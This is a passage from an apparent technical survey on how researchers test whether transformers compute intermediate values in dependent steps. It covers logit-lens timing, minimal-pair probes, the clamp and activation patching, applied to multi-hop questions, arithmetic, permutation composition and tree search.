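| 2 | 258 of 609 | 37% | 5% | 57% |
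| 3 | 185 of 330 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 4 | 116 of 275 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

If the layer at which each value first becomes readable were random, with the same distribution for both values, each value would come first equally often. The three-hop results are close to an even split, so they are weak evidence about the order of computation. The four-hop results clearly differ from an even split, but accidental matches could produce the same pattern if they were more common for answers than for bridges. The two-hop averages show no inversion, yet the answer came first in more than a third of the questions, so an average in the right order can't establish that a model used a chain on any particular question.

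The comparison also covers only two positions. In a question like "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Misery* was born?", the bridge could form at "born" instead of at the title, and a reading at the title would miss it. If the answer appears before the bridge appears at any position, that is evidence against the model having used the chain to produce the early answer. The model could still follow the chain later and base its output on the result.

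Liu and colleagues tested the influence of the early states by replacing them with states from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the model with the inverted averages, replacing the states at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. The early states at the end of the question therefore seem to matter less in Llama 3 8B than in GPT-J.

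### Two-hop timing in a small trained model

Timing is easier to interpret in a model whose training data the researchers control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and 273,600 two-hop questions built from these facts. Every entity and relation was a single token, which suits the logit lens. A question consisted of an entity and two relations, and the model had to give the entity at the end of the chain.

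In the fully trained model, the bridge was clearly readable at the first relation by layer 5, and the answer started to become readable at the second relation at layer 6. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the second relation to the first in layers 6 to 8, accuracy dropped to almost zero. Blocking it in lower layers had almost no effect. Together with the timing, this is good evidence that the second hop uses the result of the first.

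Early in training, the answer instead became readable at a layer where the bridge was still unclear. At that stage, the model answered its training questions correctly but failed on new combinations of facts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had memorised the answers to whole questions. Here the early answer does reflect a shortcut, and the failure on new combinations supports that interpretation without relying on the readout method.

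The study also helps answer the question that back-patching leaves open. Some facts appeared in the training data only as single facts, not in two-hop questions. The trained model could recall these facts, and its accuracy was above 80% when the first hop required one, but close to zero when the second hop did. Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to which layers learned to look up facts. For single facts, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn the lookup that the second hop requires.

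They then trained a looped version that ran the same four layers twice. On questions with a familiar first hop and one of these facts as the second, accuracy rose from almost zero to 97%. Both models had a depth of eight layers, so a lack of depth didn't cause the ordinary model's failure. Its upper layers couldn't look up facts stored in its lower layers, which may also be why back-patching repairs failures in larger models.

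## Whether a readable value was computed and is used

A probe may read a value that the model hasn't computed, because the probe itself can compute it from inputs the model has merely copied. The model may also hold a value without using it. Timing studies count a readable value as a step the model has taken, so they can be wrong in both cases. It is also a mistake to conclude that a value is absent because a probe failed to read it.

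Suppose a question contains the numbers 4 and 3, and attention copies both to the last token. A flexible enough probe can learn to add them and output 7 even if the model never adds them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) points out that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on the representations it reads. It recommends also training the probe on a control task that only the probe could have learned. If the probe does well on the control task too, its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model.

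In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as parts of speech from the language model BERT's representations to test whether the model used them. They found that how well a probe could read a property didn't correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) combines tests for all of these errors into one protocol. The experiments use two standard transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two looped ones, Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B. The Ouro models, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), run their layers up to four times.

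### Minimal pairs

The protocol starts with a digit copied from the question, a value that needs no computation. Shalev Merin took school maths problems and made ten versions of each, identical except for the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten states at the last prompt token must come from that digit. The minimal-pair probe subtracts the average of the ten states from each one, which removes what they share, and reads the digit from the result.

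A standard probe uses one prompt at a time. The table compares the two methods at the last prompt token, where guessing would give 0.10. The last column shows the best single-prompt result after training on many more questions.

| Model | Minimal pairs | Standard probe | Single prompts, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
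| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

The digit is clearly present in all four models, but single-prompt probes mostly miss it because it changes the state much less than a change of question does. The minimal-pair probe removes the differences between questions by subtracting the average over versions of the same question. It tests whether a value is present, but it can't replace a standard probe on new prompts because it needs those other versions.

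Irrelevant details can also be read from the model's activations. When Shalev Merin added a sentence about benches in a park, the number of benches could be read from minimal pairs in Ouro-1.4B with scores of 0.96–1.00, and their colour with scores of 0.99–1.00. If these details reach the last token, a probe that reads a supposedly computed value there may be working from copies of the inputs.

The large gap between the two kinds of probe applies to copied digits. In small transformers trained on prompts with little variation, a standard probe read a computed value about as well as a minimal-pair probe did. Shalev Merin did not test whether computed values in language models are as hard to read as copied digits.

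### The copy ceiling and the operation swap

To test whether a value was computed, Shalev Merin varies all of its inputs and first works out how accurate a linear probe could be with only copies of those inputs. Suppose *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, and the value is whether they differ. A linear probe that receives only separate copies of *a* and *b* can be right on at most three of the four combinations. If a linear probe on the model's state gets all four right, the state must contain something that combines *a* and *b*.

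For larger problems, Shalev Merin finds this copy ceiling by training the same probe on the input digits. The idea comes from *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures what a representation adds to a baseline.

Beating the ceiling shows that the model combined its inputs, but not that it added them. A layer that mixes *a* and *b* in a generic way can make their sum and their difference equally readable. The next test therefore uses pairs of problems that differ only in the operation. In one version a friend "gave her" some stickers, which requires $a+b$, and in the other the friend "took" them, which requires $a-b$.

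After removing the part of the state that copies can explain, Shalev Merin calculates how much of the remaining variance each candidate explains. $D_+$ is the share for $a+b$ minus the share for $a-b$ on plus problems, and $D_-$ is the reverse on minus problems. Their average is

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

A constant bias in the state toward differences lowers $D_+$ and raises $D_-$ by the same amount, so it doesn't change $I$. The result counts as following the operation if $D_+$ and $D_-$ are both positive, $I$ is reliably above zero, and $I$ is at least 0.30 times $N$, the average share that the needed value explains.

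The threshold of 0.30 comes from synthetic states. Shalev Merin generated 420 sets of these states, which contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no computed sum or difference. The highest ratio of $I$ to $N$ was 0.19. The threshold is that ratio multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up, and none of 420 new sets reached it.

An earlier version of the swap compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it failed its control. Shalev Merin applied it to Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote a sum or difference. The value must be present at that point, but the test didn't detect it. Probes there read even random functions of the two inputs with 0.99–1.00 accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the right operation from the wrong one.

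The variance-based version then passed two new controls, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B. In small transformers, however, it also gave positive results at positions where the value was readable but unused, and in one of 270 further synthetic sets. A positive swap is therefore good evidence that a value is present but no evidence that the model uses it.

### The clamp

To test for use, Shalev Merin replaces only the part of the state that represents the candidate value. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the value's directions, $h$ is the original state and $h'$ the state from a partner problem, the clamp computes

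$$h_{\text{new}} = h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

Everything outside those directions stays the same. If the model uses the value, its output should change to what the partner's value implies.

The directions for a sum may overlap with those for a copied input, so a simple clamp could change the answer by replacing the copy. Shalev Merin therefore first removes the copy's directions from $U$. As controls, random directions are replaced, which should do nothing, and the whole state is replaced, which should work if the position matters at all. A value counts as used if the clamp succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than the random replacement and the confidence interval for the difference is above zero.

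The most informative check uses two-hop questions in Qwen2.5-7B, which ask for the capital of the country that a given city is in. The model never writes the country. Shalev Merin tested 1,038 cities that the model knew and replaced the country's directions after layers 8, 12 and 16:

| Position | Country readable | Gain from the clamp | Whole state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city | 0.94–0.96 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
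| Last token of the prompt | 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The clamp changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs when applied at the city's name, and random directions never did. The country was just as readable at the end of the prompt, but replacing it there had no effect. A timing study that read the country only at the end of the prompt would have timed a copy that the answer didn't depend on. Biran and colleagues' late readings of the bridge entity at the last token may have the same problem.

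The country is an easy case for the clamp because removing the copied name leaves 99% of the country's directions. The clamp may miss a value that is fainter or overlaps more with the inputs.

### An unwritten sum in Ouro

Looped models might perform hidden steps, since each pass could carry out one part of a calculation. When Ouro-1.4B answers immediately, its accuracy on GSM8K rises from 6.5% after one pass to 20.0% after two and 23.0% after four. Most of this gain comes with the second pass. That pass also improves results on tests without arithmetic, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is performing more steps.

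Shalev Merin gave the model problems in which, for example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and then uses 13. The answer is $a+b-c$, or 47, and the intermediate sum of 60 never appears. The tests used the model's state just before it wrote the last digit of the answer.

There, the intermediate needed for each operation explained more of the remaining variance than the other one did. On plus problems, $a+b$ explained 0.006 of that variance and $a-b$ explained 0.004. On minus problems, $a+b$ explained 0.001 and $a-b$ explained 0.008. $D_+$ is therefore 0.002, $D_-$ is 0.007, and $I$ is 0.0045. Dividing $I$ by the needed intermediates' average share of 0.007 gives about 0.64 (0.63 from unrounded values), roughly twice the threshold. After allowing for carrying and borrowing, the ratio was 0.57, against a threshold of 0.25 set for this design. The test passed, but narrowly on plus problems,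 and the signal is less than 1% of the remaining variance.

This signal may not be an intermediate step, because $a+b$ always has the same last digit as the answer plus $c$. In Maya's problem, 60 and 7 + 3 both end in 0. The model could have computed the answer by another route and later combined it with $c$, producing what looks like the sum. No probe can distinguish these explanations, since the digit is the same in both.

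The clamp leaves it unclear whether the model uses the sum $a+b$. Replacing the directions for $a+b$ after each of the first three passes changed the last digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. Shalev Merin originally labelled the sum "not used" because the directions for $a-b$ had at least as much effect, but that comparison later proved weak, which leaves only the random directions as a control.

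Shalev Merin also looked for a running total at the end of the sentence that gives $b$, before the model reads $c$. The operation swap gave an unclear result there, and even replacing the whole state there left nearly every answer unchanged. If the model forms a running total, the answer doesn't seem to depend on a copy of it at that position. None of these results justifies counting the sum as a dependent step in Ouro.

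### When models compute sub-answers

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested whether models compute intermediate answers before writing a chain of thought. A typical problem gives $a = 1 + b$ and $b = 3 + 2$ and asks for $a$. Before the chain, their probe had 50.5% accuracy on the sub-answer $b$ and 17.9% on the answer $a$. Within the chain, its accuracy reached 95–100%. They counted a value as computed only if the probe reached 90% accuracy, and they concluded that models compute these values while writing.

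A reading below 90% is only weak evidence that a value is absent. When Shalev Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of probe read one of the copied numbers at only 59% at the last prompt token, although a readout from minimal pairs reached 100%.

High readings within a chain also need careful interpretation, because a probe may pick up whatever the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, their probe read that candidate at 0.966 and the model's eventual answer at 0.221, which was not clearly above the guessing rate of 0.186. In a different setup with Qwen3-8B, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next candidate, so the pattern isn't universal.

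In Shalev Merin's replication, the sub-answer could be read at 0.64 before the chain, and the state combined the inputs beyond the copy ceiling. These weaker tests alone would have suggested an early sub-answer, but the operation swap gave unclear results at both positions tested.

In a short version of the chain, replacing the whole state at the end of $b$'s equation changed the value the model wrote for $b$ in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit had the same effect. Clamping $b$ changed the written value in 30% of pairs when the clamp included the copy's directions and in 2% when it excluded them. Almost all of the effect came from the copied input, and the protocol can't show whether the model also held the sub-answer before the chain.

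The results are clearer when Qwen2.5-7B answers directly. Shalev Merin paired problems with the same answer but different sub-answers, such as $1 + (3+2)$ and $2 + (3+1)$. If the first problem received the second one's sub-answer, 4, but kept its own 1, the model should answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. Replacing everything stored between $b$'s equation and the token just before the answer produced the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when replacing the input digit that differed.

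This is strong evidence that the model doesn't carry the sub-answer forward by itself through those positions, and it fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. It doesn't rule out a weakly carried answer. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement gave the partner's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer position. Shalev Merin leaves that result unclear.

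The model may combine all three numbers only at the answer position, or look up a memorised result for the combination, so a correct direct answer to one of these problems is not evidence of two dependent steps. The replication covers one of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested and uses single-digit numbers. Its replacement tests include only problems that the model answered correctly.

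### Readable depth in bracket sequences

Comparing what a model represents with what its task requires is easier when the task has known rules. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). The depth after each symbol is the number of brackets still open, here 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Closing a bracket correctly requires the type of the most recently opened bracket still open, which depth doesn't determine.

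Probes could partly read both the depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, with correlations between predicted and true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions the probes had found and measured accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart. Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, removing two directions had no effect and removing eight lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5 points.

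Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket reduced accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position reduced it by only 1.4. The model's output therefore depends on attention to the matching bracket.

The model may still use depth or distance to find the matching bracket, even though neither is needed in the final state. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on states after the final layer, and removing directions there can't affect attention that has already run. When they removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys instead, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78–0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

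Removing a probe's direction may also leave the value in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a single direction could affect a model's behaviour without erasing the value from its state. If removing a direction doesn't change behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the value, unless a new probe trained after the removal also fails to find it.

### The standard for counting a step

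To count an intermediate value as a dependent step, a researcher needs evidence of three things:

1. **The model formed the value from its inputs.** The state must contain more than copies, and the value must change correctly when the inputs or the operation change.
2. **The value is present before its use.** It must be at a layer and position that the next computation can read.
3. **The value causes the next one.** Replacing it, while leaving the copied inputs alone, must change the next value as predicted. Random replacements of the same size must not.

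The country in the two-hop experiment meets this standard. A simple classifier could identify the country 38% of the time from the city's name alone, before any layer had processed it. After layer 8, it could do so at least 94% of the time, so the model had added information that the name didn't contain in readable form. The clamp at the city's position changed the capital. These results support a lower bound of two hops, from city to country and from country to capital.

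Longer chains need the same evidence at each link. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) examined a model that answers ten-hop questions in six passes. Replacing the directions representing an intermediate entity after one of the first five passes made the model give the answer implied by the new entity in 79–99% of cases. The next two entities in the chain usually changed to match. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99% of cases. The model therefore uses the entity's identity, not a trace of the question that led to it.

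These results are strong evidence that the intermediate entities affect what follows. But to count the next two entities as successive steps, a researcher would also have to check, as with the permutation products, that holding the first fixed stops the second from changing.

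## Patching restricted to chosen layers and positions

The clamp replaces only the part of a state that represents one value, so researchers must know which value to look for and which directions encode it. A coarser kind of activation patching replaces the whole state, but only after one layer and at chosen token positions. Repeating this at every layer shows where the model keeps the information behind its answer, and how long it still reads it there. The procedure has four steps:

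1. Choose two prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different answers. Call one the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt.
2. Run the clean prompt and save its states.
3. Run the corrupted prompt, but insert the clean states at the chosen positions after layer $\ell$. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer, then repeat for other layers and positions.

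The usual score is the normalised logit difference. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's answer to the clean prompt $x$, and $\hat{y}'$ its answer to the corrupted prompt $x'$. For any run, $\mathrm{LD} = \log p(\hat{y}) - \log p(\hat{y}')$ measures how strongly the model prefers the clean answer. The score is

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

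A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect. If LD is 4 for the clean prompt, −4 for the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

Suppose the prompts differ in one word. Restoring that word's state before the first layer undoes the change completely, so the score is 1. By later layers, other positions have already received information from the corrupted version, and restoring the word's own state can't undo that. If the patch works after layer 9 but has no effect after layer 10, then layer 10 was the last to move information about the word from that position to others. At the last token position, the score starts at 0 and reaches 1 once all the information about the changed word that affects the output has arrived there.

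Like residual erasure, a deadline shows when the model last reads a position, but it doesn't measure used depth because it doesn't show how many steps follow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also note that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If both contain the same second number, for example, the test can't show when the model reads that number.

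### Patterns for four algorithms

Deadlines are more informative when researchers know what pattern each method the model might use would produce. Li and colleagues worked out these patterns for the permutation puzzle, using prompts that differ only in the first instruction. In what they call prefix patching, they restored all positions from the first up to a chosen one. For each layer, they found the shortest prefix that brings back the clean answer.

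Take the earlier example with eight instructions. A model that composes in pairs has the product of instructions 1–2 at position 2 after layer 1, and the product of 1–4 at position 4 after layer 2. The final answer depends on the first instruction only through these products. The restored prefix must therefore reach position 2 after layer 1 and position 4 after layer 2. The table gives the shortest prefix for three methods:

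| After layer | One after another | In pairs | All at once in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The prefix grows by one position per layer if the model works step by step, and doubles with each layer if the model composes in pairs. If the model uses a constant-depth method, the prefix jumps to the full length after a fixed number of layers.

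Li and colleagues also considered a parity-assisted method. The model first works out in a few early layers whether the combined permutation is odd or even, then finds the rest of the answer by combining permutations in pairs. If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, the prefix doubles in length as before. If their parities differ, the last position holds the wrong parity after those early layers, so restoring a prefix long enough for the pairwise method recovers only part of the answer.

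Probes should show matching patterns. The model has to give the order of the objects after each of 100 instructions. After layer 5, a probe should read about 5 of these 100 orders if the model works step by step, and 32 if it works in pairs. With a constant-depth method, all 100 should become readable after the same few layers. With the parity-assisted method, a separate probe for odd or even should succeed at every position in early layers, while the full order becomes readable only gradually.

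### Results on three and five objects

Li and colleagues generated a million series of 100 permutations, some with three objects and some with five. They used 90% for training and the rest for analysis. Most of their models started as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained to predict ordinary text, but they also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes.

The trained models fell into two groups, which matched the pairwise and parity-assisted patterns. Patching and probing always classified each model the same way. In both groups, the number of running results that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. Parity became readable much earlier than the full order in the parity-assisted group, but only at the last layer or not at all in the pairwise group.

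Testing prompt pairs with the same parity separately from pairs with different parity distinguished the two parts of the parity-assisted method. When the two prompts had the same parity, the prefix doubled in both groups of models. When their parity differed, the parity-assisted models showed a nearly constant-depth pattern, which placed the parity computation at around layers 3 to 5. Some early attention heads in these models attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, which a model would need to do to count them. The clearest of these heads, in a three-object model, gave odd permutations significantly more attention at 90% of the series lengths tested, while no head in the pairwise models did so at more than 6%.

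The groups also failed differently on long series. Pairwise models began to get the order and the parity wrong at the same length, while parity-assisted models could still give the correct parity at lengths where they got the order wrong. The pairwise models generally stayed accurate on longer series than the parity-assisted models did.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which of the two methods a model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between them. Pythia models usually learned the pairwise method if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-assisted method if they had not. Training a pretrained Pythia model first to predict only parity made it consistently learn the parity-assisted method. Model size made little difference.

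None of the models seemed to work step by step, and the length of the series explains much of this. A 12-layer model that did one composition per layer could follow at most 13 instructions, whereas composing in pairs covers 100 instructions in seven layers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a transformer would learn if it had enough layers for every step. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists pairwise composition among the strategies that transformers learn instead of step-by-step updates.

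Li and colleagues found no constant-depth method either, although one exists for three objects. This method tracks the parity and a count of rotations modulo 3. Training evidently doesn't always produce the shallowest solution.

The doubling prefix alone doesn't prove that a model composes in pairs. The model could pass the first instruction unchanged from position 1 to 2, then to 4 and 8, and do all the composing at the end. This is unlikely, since probes could read the results of longer and longer series at successive layers. Li and colleagues call their patterns necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, so the patterns alone don't establish a lower bound on the depth a model uses.

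### Six elements in eight layers

In *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer*, Brendan Long (2026) chose series short enough for a step-by-step method to fit within the models' eight layers. The task was to combine six elements of the dihedral group D₃, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which behave exactly like the six permutations of three objects.

Getting a model to work step by step at all was difficult. In an earlier attempt with chains of plus and minus signs, the model learned to count the minus signs, which takes only one layer. On the triangle task, Long found that ordinary transformers trained to predict every token always memorised the answers. There are only 6⁶, or 46,656, possible series. Long sometimes succeeded by training a model on the final answer alone until it was always right, and only then on every token, while giving longer series more weight.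 Whether this worked depended on the random starting point.

In a model trained in these two phases, the logit lens showed the six running results appearing at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Long interprets this pattern as a mostly sequential method, with one step where the model looks up a combined result.

The staircase suggests fewer than six dependent steps. A result can't build on another that forms in the same layer at an earlier position, so the longest chain through these readings has four stages, at layers 1, 3, 4 and 5. It would have five if the second result forms in layer 2, which is possible because its probability at layer 1 was 26%, barely above the 17% expected by chance. The first running result may also be just the first element, since combining six elements takes five compositions.

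Long then tested at which layers the model needs each position. In the step-by-step method, each position has a critical layer, after which later computation should no longer use the running result there. Zeroing the states after the critical layer left accuracy near 100%, but zeroing them at the critical layer made it collapse. The exceptions were one position where the model partly recovered and another where it seemed to use a different method.

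The harmless deletions in later layers are a useful control, because they show that zeroing a state doesn't always disrupt the model. Together with the staircase, the results are good evidence that the model uses different positions at successive layers. However, deleting a whole state removes both the copied element and the running result, so the test can't show which of them the later layers depended on.

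A second model, trained to predict every token from the start, showed no intermediate results above chance. Its answer began to appear at layer 3, and deleting states at the critical layers had no effect. Long concludes that the model memorised the table. The results rule out one composition per layer, but three layers are enough to combine six elements in pairs, and the logit lens could have missed the products. Testing the model on series left out of training would help distinguish memorisation from composition.

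The two models had the same architecture and solved the same task, but one used a longer chain than the other.

### Searching a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a clearer one-step-per-layer method in a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, which they trained to find paths in 16-node trees. The prompt lists the tree's links in random order, then gives a goal and the root. The model has to write the path from root to goal one node at a time, so at each fork it has to work out which branch leads to the goal before it writes the next node. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

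The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is A → B → C → G:

1. In layer 1, attention combines the two ends of each link at one position and copies the goal G to the last position.
2. In layer 2, the last position finds the link that ends in G and fetches its start, C.
3. In layer 3, it finds the link that ends in C and fetches B.
4. In layer 4, it finds the link that ends in B and fetches A, the current node. The next node to write is therefore B.

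With six layers, the model can climb five links this way.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input where, according to the hypothesis, it should represent the same thing. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two links above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work equally well. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's loss, the score is

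$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{scrubbed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the replacements did not worsen the model's predictions, and 0 means that the model predicted no better than it would by giving every token the same probability. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five links.

This is strong evidence about what each head writes. Each head needs the previous node to find the next link. If every head gets that node from the head before it, the model uses six attention steps in a row, the most that six layers allow. A researcher could confirm this by inserting a different node at one layer and checking that all later nodes change to match.

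For longer paths, the model also builds partial paths at other positions, storing them at tokens that carry no needed information, such as commas. Each partial path starts at some node in the tree and climbs from there, even if the goal appears later in the input. The last position can then join these partial paths to its own. By layer 4, a position can have climbed three links, so joining two such paths covers six.

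To test whether the model needs these partial paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the states at the working-memory positions after layer 4 with states from another tree. They tested only forks, where the model has a choice of next step. This had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The model therefore solves the longer problems partly through parallel computation.

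When even the partial paths are not enough, the model relies on a heuristic in its last two layers, which favour nodes directly below the current one that have further nodes below them. This often works because long paths have few side branches. The analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, though a preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms.

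Another small model, also with six layers and one head per layer, learned a more parallel search. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained it on graphs in which several paths may lead to the same node. Its tokens could also attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't allow. For each node, the model stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets into larger ones. It performed almost perfectly on problems that required looking up to 20 steps ahead, far more than one step per layer would allow. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which each such layer doubles the search distance.

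### Deadlines in pretrained models

Models trained on ordinary text also seem to have deadlines. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma 2 9B short texts like "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. They added unrelated sentences to make the task harder. The model has to interpret "bank" before the question's tokens attend to it.

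Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the fishing rod in five layers at a time, which lowered accuracy only when those layers were in the first half of the model. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised accuracy, again only in the first half. By around layer 20, the logit lens could distinguish questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. A better interpretation of "bank" that forms after about the middle of the model therefore comes too late to change the answer.

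Lepori and colleagues repaired many wrong answers by moving a later state of "bank" to an earlier layer, as back-patching does for two-hop questions. The repair worked about as well when they kept the moved state unchanged through the layers in between, so that it was not processed again. They conclude that the order of events matters more than the extra computation, but the moved state had still been through more layers than the one it replaced.

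In mental arithmetic, the period in which positions exchange information can be very short. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted Llama 3 8B in stages on problems such as 42 + 20 − 15:

1. After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many problems that had the same token in that place. This kept the number itself but removed everything specific to the other numbers.
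2. In the next two layers, only the last position could read other positions.
3. In the remaining layers, the last position had to finish the calculation alone.

All positions could still attend to a marker at the start of the text, because the model failed without it.

The restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model got right. Removing the information from one more layer caused a sharp drop. The method also worked on most other combinations of plus and minus, but it kept only 31% of the correct answers for A − B + C, where Llama 3 8B itself was right only 30% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 97%.

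The model therefore doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier position and carry the result forward, which agrees with Shalev Merin's replacement tests on direct answers. The last 17 of the 32 layers are enough to combine the three numbers. However, 17 isn't an upper bound on the depth of the whole calculation, because the first 15 layers still process each number separately. The model may also calculate differently without the restrictions.

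### Family stories of two to ten hops

Csordás and colleagues' depth score didn't rise with the number of hops. Curth and colleagues used better-controlled questions to look for a change as hops increase. They generated family stories with 2 to 10 relationships, each ending in an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token, so the model has to compute it in one forward pass.

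The experiment covered models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and used the logit lens to read their predictions on 100 stories of each length. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all lengths. In Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. These larger models may need more layers for longer chains, but the logit lens only shows when an answer becomes readable.

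Curth and colleagues started with stories that mention only brothers and sisters and changed one relationship, for example from "brother" to "father", which changes the correct answer from a sibling to an uncle or aunt. They then patched the original state back in at one position and one layer and measured the recovery by the normalised logit difference, with negative values set to zero. They used up to 30 stories for each model and length.

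In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers, and it also began to reach the last position earlier. Curth and colleagues conclude that the models use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. The extra layers are at the start of the process, so the result is not evidence that longer chains continue into later layers.

There are several reasons to interpret this result cautiously:

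- **The stories allow a shortcut.** A brother's brother is again a brother, so one relationship and a person's gender determine the answer. A ten-hop story of this kind doesn't require ten dependent steps.
- **Longer stories contain more text.** A changed word in the middle has more words after it that can read it early, even if the model performs no additional steps.
- **The answers could be wrong.** Curth and colleagues included every story in which the change altered the model's prediction, whether or not either prediction was correct.

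They repeated the test on stories with more varied relationships, which addresses the shortcut. Information again left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the last position earlier. So the evidence that pretrained models adapt their depth to the length of the chain is weak.

The effect became clearer when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They either changed only the attention weights, using a method called LoRA that restricts how much they can change, or retrained all the weights. They also replaced the names with numbered persons so that the models couldn't memorise families. The last column gives the perplexity of GPT-2 Large on ordinary text, which shows how well it still predicts other material:

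| Training on stories | Longer stories become readable later | Layers that move information in longer stories | Accuracy on 11–15 hops | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | in some larger models | start earlier | not part of this test | 15.6 |
| Attention only | no | start earlier and end later | stays high | 15.7 |
| All weights | yes | start earlier and end later, over a wider range | falls | over 1,000 |

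Models with fully retrained weights show the clearest sign of using more layers for longer chains, but they can no longer predict ordinary text. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model has to reserve some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens. They also suggest that the fully retrained models fail on longer stories because stories of the lengths used in training already take up all their layers.

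### Copies, backups and unlisted algorithms

Restoring a whole state copies every value in it. In a parity-assisted permutation model, the state at one position may contain the original instruction, the product of several instructions, and the parity. Li and colleagues separated parity from the rest by choosing pairs of prompts that differed in one but not the other. Where researchers can't construct such pairs, patching can show that a position matters at a certain layer, but not which of its values the model uses.

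Blocking attention has the same weakness. In multi-hop questions, blocking early attention to the last position makes the right answer less likely, which some researchers take as evidence that the bridge entity reaches the last position this way. Liu and colleagues, who reported layer-order inversion, argue that the block may instead remove cues that help the model recall the final answer directly.

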